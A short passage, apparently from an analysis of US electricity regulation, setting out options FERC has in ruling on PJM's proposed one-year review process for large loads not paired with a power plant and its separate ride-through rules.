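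FERC could accept PJM's one-year review as an improvement on the current tariff, even though it is longer than FERC's own 60 to 90 days, and keep the show cause case open on study times for loads that aren't paired with a power plant. It could also reject the review but approve the separate ride-through rules, which PJM wants in force two months before the date it requested for a decision on the rest.
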